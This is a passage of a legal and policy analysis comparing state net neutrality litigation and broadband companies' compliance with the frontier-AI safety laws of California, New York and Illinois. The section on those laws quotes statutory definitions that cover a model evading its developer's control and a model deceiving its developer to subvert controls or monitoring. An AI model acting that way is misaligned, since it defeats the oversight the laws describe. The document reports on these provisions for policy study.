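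A statement by two justices is not binding, so *Lange* remains the law in Minnesota and the six other states of the Eighth Circuit. None of the states that adopted net neutrality laws or orders is in that circuit, which is one reason no court has had to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts. If Minnesota copied SB 822, it would start in a much weaker legal position than California did.

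### SB 822 on hold

California's net neutrality law, SB 822, went unenforced for its first two years under an agreement between the state and the plaintiffs challenging it. The Justice Department sued on 30 September 2018, within hours of Governor Brown's signature. Four trade associations representing cable, telephone and wireless companies sued a few days later. Both suits relied mainly on the FCC's order, and the associations added a claim about interstate commerce. California was already one of the states challenging the order in *Mozilla*, which would probably settle much of the dispute. On 26 October the state agreed not to enforce SB 822 until *Mozilla* ended, and the plaintiffs agreed to pause their lawsuits.

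The law formally took effect on 1 January 2019, but nobody enforced it. *Mozilla* was decided that October, and no party took it to the Supreme Court. On 5 August 2020 the challengers renewed their request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. After the change of president, the Justice Department withdrew its suit on 8 February 2021. Judge John Mendez refused the associations' request in a ruling from the bench on 23 February, and they appealed on 9 March. California began enforcing the law on 25 March.

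California began enforcing SB 822 almost 27 months after the law took effect and almost 30 months after the governor signed it, though no judge blocked it in that time. The agreement spared California the risk of an early injunction but left people in the state without the law's protections. New York kept fighting in court and faced a longer delay, with its broadband price law on hold for 43 months, from June 2021 to January 2025. In both states the industry lost on preemption but still avoided the rule for more than two years, a delay that matters for any law aimed at a fast-moving technology.

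The appeal failed on 28 January 2022. In April the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and in May the associations dropped it. SB 822 has therefore never been through a trial or received a final judgment.

### Bonta: surrendered and unused authority

Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion for the Ninth Circuit treated the case as a choice between the two Supreme Court precedents. In the tanker case, the Secretary had a power and declined to use it. The FCC had surrendered its power by moving broadband to Title I, which put it in the same position as in the depreciation case. The associations argued that the FCC had exercised its discretion over classification and had not abdicated anything. Schroeder agreed that the FCC had exercised discretion, but said that doing so had eliminated its authority over net neutrality.

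The associations had a precedent from the Ninth Circuit itself, which in 1994 had let the FCC override stricter state rules on telephone companies that also sold information services. The FCC had stopped requiring the companies to run those services as separate businesses, adopted milder safeguards, and barred the states from requiring separation. Schroeder distinguished the case because the FCC had then adopted federal safeguards that state rules could interfere with, whereas in 2018 it removed its net neutrality rules and put no conduct rules in their place.

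The FCC's withdrawal in 2018 was incomplete because it kept its disclosure rule. The associations argued that requiring only disclosure was the federal safeguard and that it barred stronger state rules. The panel answered that the D.C. Circuit had upheld disclosure as a reasonable way to protect consumers but had not held that it displaced state laws that go further.

The industry also argued that Congress itself had blocked state rules. Two provisions of the Communications Act forbid treating information services and certain mobile services as common carriers. The associations read these as exempting the services from all common-carrier rules, including state ones. But the provisions limit how companies may be treated "under this chapter", meaning the federal Act, and do not mention the states. Congress also provided in the 1996 Act that the Act would not displace state law unless it did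 so expressly.

The associations also argued that only the federal government may regulate interstate communications. The judges pointed to state privacy laws for broadband customers in Maine, Nevada and Minnesota, and to the many provisions in which Congress had barred particular kinds of state communications rules. Congress would not have needed those provisions if states were already excluded from the whole field. In addition, SB 822 applies only to service sold to customers in California.

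Schroeder's opinion went further than *Mozilla*. The D.C. Circuit had left the FCC free to show that a particular state law undermined its order. The Ninth Circuit, reviewing a particular state law, concluded that without the authority to preempt, "it does not much matter" whether the law conflicts with the agency's policy. On this reasoning, conflict preemption applies only when a state law conflicts with the Act or with a rule the FCC does have power to make, most obviously the disclosure rule. For example, federal law would presumably preempt a state law that forbade providers to publish the speeds the FCC requires them to publish.

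The panel was reviewing the refusal of a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the associations were unlikely to succeed. Judge Clifford Wallace agreed with the result and wrote separately to warn litigants against reading too much into such rulings, since a trial might produce different facts. His warning matters less than usual here, because the argument about the FCC's authority hardly depends on facts. It matters more for the interstate-commerce claim, which the panel did not decide.

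### James: a final judgment on a harder law

After the trial judge blocked New York's price law in 2021, both sides agreed that he should turn his reasoning into a final judgment so that the state could appeal at once. The Second Circuit's reversal in April 2024 therefore settled the preemption claims, whereas *Bonta* had only estimated their chances. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Upholds NY Affordable Broadband Act* notes that Judge Richard Sullivan dissented mainly because he thought the agreed judgment deprived the court of jurisdiction. According to the majority's account of his dissent, he also accepted the industry's view that the FCC's decision to reclassify broadband displaced state rate rules.

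The law was harder to defend because price regulation is the core of common carriage. The industry argued that Congress had reserved the rates of interstate communications services to the federal government. Judge Alison Nathan, writing for the majority, responded with the history of cable television. When cable was lightly regulated under Title I, as broadband is now, eleven states regulated what cable companies could charge or had laws on the subject. A three-judge court upheld Nevada's system in 1968, and the Supreme Court affirmed. In 1984 Congress took most of that power away from the states through an express provision, which it would not have needed if the field had already been exclusively federal.

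The industry's strongest textual argument was that the federal electricity and gas statutes use similar jurisdictional language, and courts have read them as giving a federal agency exclusive control of interstate wholesale rates. Nathan replied that before Congress passed those statutes, the Supreme Court had held that the Constitution barred states from regulating those rates. Congress was filling a gap that the states could not fill, and broadband had no such gap.

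The majority followed *Mozilla* and *Bonta* on the 2018 order. Quoting a 1976 case, it saw a "vital difference" between an agency declining to use a power and trying to keep others out of an area where it has none. The industry argued that *Mozilla* covered only the FCC's explicit ban on state rules, and that the order could still displace state laws by implication. Nathan wrote that the industry's briefs did not explain why an ambiguity that gives the FCC no power to preempt expressly should let it preempt by implication. She also noted that several of the plaintiffs had lobbied for Title I so that the FCC would have no authority over them.

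The day before the ruling, the FCC had voted to put broadband back under Title II while promising not to regulate rates. The Free State Foundation (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation, reported law professor Daniel Lyons's argument that this promise was itself a use of Title II forbearance, which the Act protects from state interference. If so, the order restoring federal net neutrality would have put New York's price law in far more danger than the repeal did. Courts never had to decide the question because the Sixth Circuit set the new order aside.

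The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on 16 December 2024, which leaves *James* standing but does not endorse it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had backed the appeal, warned in *N.Y. State Telecomm. Ass'n v. James* (2024) that the Second Circuit's reasoning would also let states regulate the prices of email and text messaging. That seems correct as far as preemption by the FCC is concerned. But the reasoning does not limit what Congress could forbid by statute, so the warning is an argument for going to Congress.

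The group also urged the Court to hold that Congress itself had shielded broadband from state common-carrier rules. This is now the industry's most promising argument. Because the Sixth Circuit attributed the Title I classification to the Act, companies can argue that Congress chose nonregulation and that no agency's powers are involved. They would still have to overcome the words "under this chapter" and the 1996 clause preserving state law, both of which the Ninth Circuit found decisive.

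### Three kinds of federal inaction

The cases look inconsistent until one separates the reasons why Washington is not regulating something.

| Kind of inaction | What happened | Example | Can the agency's policy displace state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority held but unused | Congress gave an agency a power and the agency decided against using it | Large tankers in Puget Sound; Title II duties the FCC waives | Yes, if the decision amounts to a judgment that no one should regulate |
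| Authority disclaimed | An agency had a lawful route to a power and chose a classification without it | Broadband after the 2018 repeal | No, in the D.C., Ninth and Second Circuits |
| Authority never granted | Congress gave no agency the power | Depreciation for local telephone rates; the safety of frontier AI models | No |

When an agency has the power to regulate but chooses not to, whether its choice blocks state law depends partly on its reason. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards on boat propellers and decided against it. The Supreme Court still allowed a man whose wife had died in a propeller accident to sue the manufacturer under state law. The Coast Guard had declined because it lacked the evidence for a national rule, not because it had concluded that boats should be free of any such duty.

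From 2015 to 2018 the FCC held Title II power over broadband but declined to use much of it, choosing, for example, not to regulate prices. In 2018 it disclaimed that power, and the three appeals courts ruled on that situation. Since the Sixth Circuit's decision in January 2025, broadband has been closer to a subject that Congress never gave the FCC this power over. The change helps states in disputes with the agency, because Williams's point that the FCC could always take its power back no longer applies.

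Frontier AI is a case of authority never granted. Congress has given no agency the power to set safety rules for frontier models or to require developers to publish safety frameworks, and it has not told any agency to decide whether developers should be free of such duties. It has created neither a strict regime nor a light one for officials to choose between. An administration that wants AI lightly regulated has only a preference, as the FCC did in the depreciation case, so federal officials who oppose the state AI laws have searched for other agency powers to use against them. The closest precedent may be *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). After federal controls on oil prices expired, oil companies argued that Congress must have wanted a free market everywhere. The Supreme Court refused to infer a ban on Puerto Rico's own price rules from the absence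 of federal ones.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial capacity, to make companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer might point to this as a closer example of the government giving up a power, but it is hard to see it as giving up a power over safety. The government had collected information under a statute about production for national defence, and revoking a reporting duty is very different from deciding that no state may impose one.

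States defending AI laws would also lack some advantages they had in the broadband cases. Judges in those cases relied heavily on text that protects state authority, including the 1996 clause and the Act's references to state regulators. AI has no such text because there is no statute to contain it. New York could also show that states had regulated cable prices for years, which supported the usual presumption that Congress does not displace traditional state powers by accident. No state regulated frontier models until recently, so a developer could question whether the presumption applies, although states have regulated dangerous products and deceptive business practices for much longer.

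Where a developer sues affects how much of this a judge must accept. Federal trial judges in California and New York must follow *Bonta* and *James*, respectively. Neither ruling binds courts in Illinois, which is in the Seventh Circuit, so a developer suing in Chicago could ask the court to adopt *Lange* instead. The developer would then have to identify a federal policy of nonregulation. In *Lange* that policy came from a statute that sorts communications services into regulated and lightly regulated kinds, but no federal statute sorts AI models that way.

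## Did broadband companies apply state rules nationwide?

Judge Williams predicted in his *Mozilla* dissent that a provider forced to follow California's rules for some of its traffic would in practice follow them for all of it. One well-known case fits his prediction. In 2021 AT&T ended a free-data offer nationwide and blamed California's law. Other evidence supports him less. Mobile carriers were limiting video speeds nationwide before any state law took effect, and there is little sign that the state laws stopped them. New York's price law seems to have changed companies' offerings only in that state.

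A company can respond to a state law in several ways that look alike from the outside. Suppose a state bans phone companies from exempting their own video apps from data caps. A company might drop the exemption only in that state (in-state compliance) or everywhere (national compliance). It might stop selling phone plans in the state. Or it might never have offered the exemption, in which case the law changes nothing.

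A company that treats customers in California and Texas the same way may be applying California's rule in Texas. It may also be doing what it would have done without the rule, or ignoring the rule in both states. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the company did before the law took effect and what else changed around the same time.

### AT&T's free-data offer

On 17 March 2021, eight days before California began enforcing SB 822, AT&T announced that it would end its "sponsored data" programme, which let a company pay AT&T so that customers could use the company's app without using up their monthly data. AT&T's own video businesses were among the sponsors and marketed the free data as Data Free TV. AT&T said in *Impact of California ‘Net Neutrality’ Law on Free Data Services* (2021) that it had invited anyone to become a sponsor on the same terms, but few did. According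 to The Desk (2021), a media news site, the main beneficiaries were DirecTV, AT&T TV and HBO Max, all of which AT&T owned, so AT&T was largely paying itself.

SB 822's zero-rating bans clearly covered this programme in California but required nothing in the other 49 states. Even so, a spokesperson said the programme would end nationwide on 25 March, according to MediaPost's *AT&T To End 'Data Free TV'*.

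AT&T said California's law also affected its customers elsewhere because "the Internet does not recognize state borders". It called state-by-state regulation unworkable and asked Congress for a single national law. In its announcement, AT&T did not identify any technical obstacle to ending the offer in one state, but the company blamed the way its network was structured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s net neutrality law just cost AT&T wireless customers* (2021).

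Stanford's Barbara van Schewick replied the same day in *In a Win for the Open Internet, AT&T Stops Zero-Rating* (2021), pointing out that AT&T customers could already turn sponsored data on or off in their account settings. A system that could do this for one customer could do it for every customer in California.

Zero-rating is also easier to vary by state than most network practices because it is largely a matter of billing. In its 2024 order, the FCC cited billing as an example of something states could regulate differently, based on a customer's billing or service address.

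Travellers might have been a complication, since AT&T could have worried that California's law applied when a Texan watched HBO Max on a phone in Los Angeles. The Ninth Circuit later read SB 822 as covering only service sold to customers in California, which would make the billing address a good enough test, but AT&T did not have that ruling in March 2021. Some caution was understandable, though a company that valued the programme could probably have solved the problem.

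It seems more likely that the programme was not worth keeping in two versions. It had attracted few outside sponsors. FCC staff had concluded in 2017 that it appeared to break the federal rules, and with a new president in office those rules might well return. Ending it everywhere also gave AT&T an example to cite in arguing for a national law, and van Schewick accused the company of trying to score political points. AT&T would not say how many customers the change affected, according to Inquirer's *AT&T halting some free data services in response to California law*, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the programme was worth to the company.

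AT&T could also lawfully have exempted all video streaming services, including its rivals', from its data caps, as EFF noted at the time. Customers would have kept free video and HBO Max would have lost its advantage, but AT&T would have given away far more data with no sponsor paying for it.

Advocacy groups disagreed about whether the change helped people in other states. In 2022 EFF said it benefited low-income users in the other 49 states. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, considered it a loss because AT&T customers now had to find Wi-Fi or use up their data to stream. It added that the Department of Veterans Affairs feared the ban could restrict access to a subsidized video app that veterans use to see their doctors. Both groups accepted that California's law had led to a change for people in other states.

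The episode concerns one practice at one company. If AT&T really could not treat Californians differently from customers in other states, it would have to follow all of SB 822 nationwide, including the rules on throttling and on connections with other networks. In 2025, reporters asked AT&T whether it was doing so, and whether it still thought that limiting the zero-rating change to California was impossible. AT&T declined to answer, and a spokesperson said that most of the questions concerned the whole industry, according to Ars Technica's *ISPs fear wave of state laws after New York’s $15 broadband mandate* (2025).

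### Would companies have behaved the same way anyway?

Providers have long said that they would not block or throttle websites even if the law allowed it. AT&T wrote in its 2021 announcement that it delivers the content its customers want because they demand it, not because of regulation. When a judge cleared the way for SB 822 that February, the industry responded that it had not been throttling anyone (Ikeda, 2021, *Internet providers point to lack of throttling*). Doug Brake of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had similarly said in 2019 that providers had not really been slowing videos that competed with their own, and that he did not expect them to start (ITIF, 2019, *Wiener Hails California Net Neutrality Prospects After Mixed Ruling*).

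If that is right, SB 822's bans on blocking and throttling cost the companies almost nothing, and their uniform behaviour across the country is not evidence that California's law influenced what they did in other states.

The FCC's 2024 record is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. The agency considered the two areas where SB 822 arguably goes further than the federal rules, zero-rating and interconnection, and found "no record evidence" that these provisions had unduly burdened or interfered with interstate service. But the FCC wanted to leave the law standing, and most of the parties who raised these provisions supported them, so nobody examined the question very closely.

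Still, the companies had good reason to supply such evidence if they had it. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2020), the trade associations alleged that SB 822 regulates "far outside the borders" of California and unduly burdens interstate commerce. After the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on preemption in 2022, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the associations could still try to prove at trial that the law imposed significant obligations on service to customers outside California. The associations dropped the case that May. They may have had other reasons to stop, such as the risk of a worse precedent. But if SB 822 had forced the providers to rebuild their national networks, they would probably have said so, with figures, in one of these proceedings.

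### What tests on phones found

The best evidence about what carriers did comes from Wehe, a phone app developed by a team led by Northeastern University researchers. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,045,413 tests that 126,249 people ran on their own devices between January 2018 and January 2019.

The researchers recorded the traffic that an app such as YouTube produces when it streams a video. When someone runs a test, Wehe sends that recording between the person's phone and the researchers' server. It also sends a copy in which every 1 is changed to a 0 and every 0 to a 1. The copy's packets have the same sizes and timing, but the carrier's equipment can no longer recognize them as YouTube. If the original recording travels more slowly than the copy, the carrier is probably slowing it because of its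 content. The team did this for five video services, Spotify and Skype video calls.

A single test can mislead, for example if the phone signal drops halfway through, so the researchers pooled all the tests of each app on each network and looked for clusters at a particular speed. Ordinary congestion produces a wide range of speeds, whereas a deliberate limit makes many tests land on the same speed, and only for the recognizable copy. The researchers also ran the tests in their laboratory with SIM cards they bought from the four largest US mobile carriers, and the results were consistent.

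All four carriers were limiting the speed of at least some video:

| Carrier | Tests | Speed limit found on video |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 69,016 | 4 megabits per second (Mbps) in most throttled tests, 2 Mbps in others |
| AT&T | 46,013 | 1.5 Mbps |
| T-Mobile | 39,820 | 1.5 Mbps, in some apps only after the first 6 or 7 megabytes |
| Sprint | 35,295 | 2 Mbps, in a small share of tests |

With the limits in place, Netflix and YouTube generally streamed at a lower resolution than when the researchers hid the traffic inside an encrypted connection, even though the networks could carry at least 20 Mbps. The carriers were only partly responsible for the low resolution, since Netflix and Amazon also defaulted to low resolutions on mobile connections.

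Carriers often justify such limits as protection against congestion. But Li and colleagues could compare day with night for 71 combinations of network and app, and they found no effect of the time of day in 60. Four others had too few tests to judge. In the remaining seven, throttling was less common during busy hours, possibly because the network was then too slow for the limit to show up.

These results cast some doubt on the companies' assurances. When the researchers asked Sprint in October 2018 about signs that it had slowed Skype calls, a spokesperson denied that it singled out any content provider. By then the Skype tests no longer showed throttling, but laboratory tests in January 2019 showed that Sprint was slowing particular video services. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2018) complained that providers advertise "no throttling" and then reserve the right to throttle in the fine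 print.

A carrier could answer that it disclosed a limit on video quality as part of a cheaper plan. Several providers sold more expensive plans without such limits, and AT&T let customers switch its limit off. A company that slows all video on a budget plan might still sincerely promise not to slow Netflix to help its own service. But T-Mobile did not treat all video alike. It delivered several megabytes from Netflix, NBC Sports and Amazon at full speed before applying the limit, and it slowed YouTube from the start.

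On home internet, by contrast, the researchers found no throttling by Comcast or most other providers. The American exceptions included the satellite companies Viasat and Hughes, which have less capacity to spare. For more than seven months of the study, no federal rule banned throttling and California was not yet enforcing its own, but most home providers apparently did not start. They may have held back because lawsuits were pending and the federal rules could well return. But SB 822's throttling ban probably required little change to home service.

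**Did state laws change the mobile carriers' behaviour?** Li and colleagues found that nearly all the throttling on US mobile networks began before June 2018, while the federal ban was still formally in force. Most carriers then kept the same limits for the rest of the study. Washington's ban took effect during that period, so throttling there should have begun to differ from other states' if carriers were complying only in Washington. The researchers compared states partly to check for the effects of state laws, and found only temporary differences consistent with random noise.

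This is weak evidence about Washington itself. If tests were distributed in proportion to population, the state would account for only about 4,000 of the roughly 190,000 tests on the four carriers, spread over seven apps and a whole year. The same evidence is better at showing that the carriers did not apply Washington's rule nationwide, because doing so would have ended their throttling across the country.

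Li and colleagues found no throttling on mobile networks in France, where throttling is illegal and they had a large sample. They attributed how often throttling occurred in the United States partly to the difference in regulation. That suggests a ban can work when companies take it seriously, though French networks may differ from American ones in other ways.

All of this came before California began enforcement in March 2021. Shmeis describes later work in *Measuring How Networks Manage Internet Traffic Helps Uphold Net Neutrality*, an undated article that appears to come from after that point. Users had run more than two million tests by then. Her team built a tool that checks whether a slowdown occurs inside the customer's own provider or elsewhere along the route. They tried it on five popular US providers that openly disclosed limits on video, and it located the slowdown inside the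 networks of four. The fifth applied its limit only after a delay, which the tool could not yet handle. Disclosed video limits were so still common, but Shmeis does not say in which states the tests took place.

Someone could settle much of this by comparing California with other states before and after March 2021. Wehe records each user's location to within about ten kilometres unless the user declines, and its test data are now public. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

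Any carrier that still limits video in California may have trouble defending the practice under SB 822. The law permits app-neutral traffic management, but a limit on video alone is not app-neutral, and one that applies at three in the morning is not an obvious response to congestion. A carrier might argue that the customer chose the plan, but customers cannot waive the law's protections. No court has ruled on these arguments.

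### Leaving New York, and coming back

New York's price law drew three different responses from companies operating in the state. T-Mobile complied reluctantly, and within New York. It set up low-income plans, which led to a November 2026 agreement with the attorney general. Gonella reported that the agreement requires T-Mobile to remove the plans' data caps and offer them in more places.

Verizon and Charter, which have large home internet businesses in New York, had less to change. The state's utility regulator said in 2024 that they already offered low-income plans that met or nearly met the law's terms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Fixed Wireless Back in New York* (2026).

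On 15 January 2025, the day the law took effect, AT&T stopped selling Internet Air, a home internet service that runs over its mobile network, in the state. It told existing customers that the service would end on 1 March and that their last 45 days would be free. Their mobile phone service did not change. The company said that the law's "harmful rate regulations" made it uneconomical to invest there, according to Community Networks' *States Should Consider Adopting Their Own Affordable Broadband Law*.

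Two days after the withdrawal, trade groups cited it in asking the Supreme Court to reconsider its refusal to hear their challenge to the law. In the New York State Telecommunications Association's *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2025), they wrote that they had warned providers might leave New York "rather than sell at a loss", and that this had now happened. They listed ten cities that had lost the service, including New York City and Buffalo, and noted that AT&T still sold it in 47 other states and the District of Columbia. The Court denied the request.

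AT&T had little to lose by withdrawing Internet Air from New York. It has no wired home network there, and only about 2 percent of the state's residents could get the service, according to Community Networks, which supports price laws like New York's. Some customers had to find another provider, but the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a company with millions of customers in the state would stop serving them.

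It was also temporary. AT&T resumed selling the service in New York in 2026, while the price law was still in force, as a spokesperson confirmed to Broadband Breakfast that July. The exemption that federal officials want for companies receiving BEAD money does not explain the return, because AT&T won no BEAD funding in New York. Perhaps AT&T had concluded that few households would ask for the cheap plan. Very few had signed up for T-Mobile's plans, though T-Mobile had made them hard to find. AT&T's return undercuts its claim that the law made the business uneconomical.

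A price rule gives a company little reason to comply nationally, because each eligible household that takes a $15 plan may cost it money, and extending the offer to other states would multiply that expense. By contrast, dropping a free-data offer with few outside sponsors costs little and saves the company from running two versions. Companies are most likely to comply nationally when separating one state's customers is more trouble than the practice is worth. That seems to have been true of AT&T's zero-rating, even though it was technically possible to separate the customers.

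### The missing enforcement cases

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought any public cases under SB 822. Anita Taff-Rice, a telecommunications lawyer, noted in *Net Neutrality gets green light, but so far no enforcement in sight* (2022) that there had been none fifteen months after the law became enforceable. She suggested that one reason was that consumers who think a provider has broken the law have to wait for the attorney general to act.

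The law may have had an effect despite the lack of cases. AT&T ended its free-data programme on the day California began enforcement. A company that expects to lose in court may change its conduct before it is sued, and the attorney general may have resolved some complaints privately.

It also doesn't show that everyone has complied. The attorney general has many other laws to enforce, and a first case over SB 822's vaguer terms would be against companies that can afford a long lawsuit.

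The lack of cases is stronger evidence of compliance when outsiders can easily see violations. A company has to advertise zero-rating for it to attract customers, so competitors and advocates would notice a banned plan quickly. The absence of zero-rating cases is therefore fairly good evidence that carriers stopped offering such plans in California. Throttling is much harder to detect. A customer whose video looks blurry cannot tell whether the cause is a weak signal, the app's settings or a limit the carrier imposed, and Wehe cannot detect slowdowns that occur where two networks connect. New York's case against T-Mobile involved violations that investigators could establish from a website's code and a plan's data cap. An SB 822 case over throttling would probably need measurements from many phones, so the absence of one is weak evidence that carriers have obeyed the ban.

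## State frontier-AI safety laws and how developers responded

AT&T could have ended its free-data programme in California alone, but an AI developer has less room to vary its conduct by state because it trains and tests a model once, then sells much the same product to everyone. The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025 mostly regulate those shared steps, so a company that follows one state's law more or less follows it everywhere.

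All three laws address the small class of disasters that frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, might cause. They require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious accidents to the state. None sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. California's legislature passed a bill closer to such a requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

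### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote California's net neutrality law. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and let the attorney general see an unredacted copy of their safety plan. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would also have required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

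OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their advice and relied on transparency.

Legislators then narrowed SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made in response to opponents' objections. The final version dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

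Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, however, supported SB 53 alongside unions and AI safety groups, although it said it would prefer a federal rule. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI also opposed it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public without holding back innovation.

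### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) adopted both thresholds. Illinois also follows them closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

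The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. If an AI agent stole $50 million on its own, the crime would be of a covered type, but the loss would be below the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

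**Safety frameworks.** A large developer must publish a framework explaining its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for deciding that a model has become dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. New York's law is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with its framework. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

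Any frontier developer that releases a new model to third parties must publish a report with basic information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. If a company keeps a model for its own use, it does not have to publish a report. The state instead receives a confidential summary of the developer's internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

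**Incident reports.** California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
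- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was meant to provoke does not count.

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and reports go to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

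**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The legislature had also removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reports a breach of SB 53, but she may have less protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

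Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the distinctive features of the Illinois law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general state law.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). These audits can show whether a company kept its promises, but they may reveal less about whether the promises were good enough, because the company wrote them.

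| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No | Yes, on internal reporting |
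| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn far more. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York figures come from the bill summary on BillTrack50.

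New York also has a specialist office to interpret the rules, which California's net neutrality law lacked. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and it can write regulations, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will fund it through assessments.

### Matching laws and "reverse federalism"

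Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote New York's original RAISE Act with different definitions from those in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced Bores's version with one that copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties word for word. Illinois used the same template in July 2026.

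OpenAI now supports this copying, which it calls "reverse federalism". If enough large states adopt matching laws, developers will in effect have a national standard, even though Congress has not passed one. By contrast, broadband companies spent more than three years in court trying to stop California's net neutrality law. AI developers have put more effort into influencing the wording of the laws than into fighting them in court, and the main threat of litigation comes from federal officials.

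OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, while asking for a federal law. But Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out to defeat Bores in his campaign for Congress.

Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging from the state laws, while Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. The laws' definitions and frameworks match, so one framework can probably serve for all three states. The deadlines, regulators and audits differ, but a company can satisfy all of them by reporting within 72 hours everywhere and hiring an auditor for Illinois. In practice, developers then follow the strictest state's rule on each point, much as Judge Williams feared would happen with broadband, though this costs them far less than rebuilding a network would.

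When states adopt the same law, they also share its gaps. In the earlier version of the RAISE Act, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, a "safety incident" could include a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. New York gave up that definition when it adopted California's.

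### What developers have published

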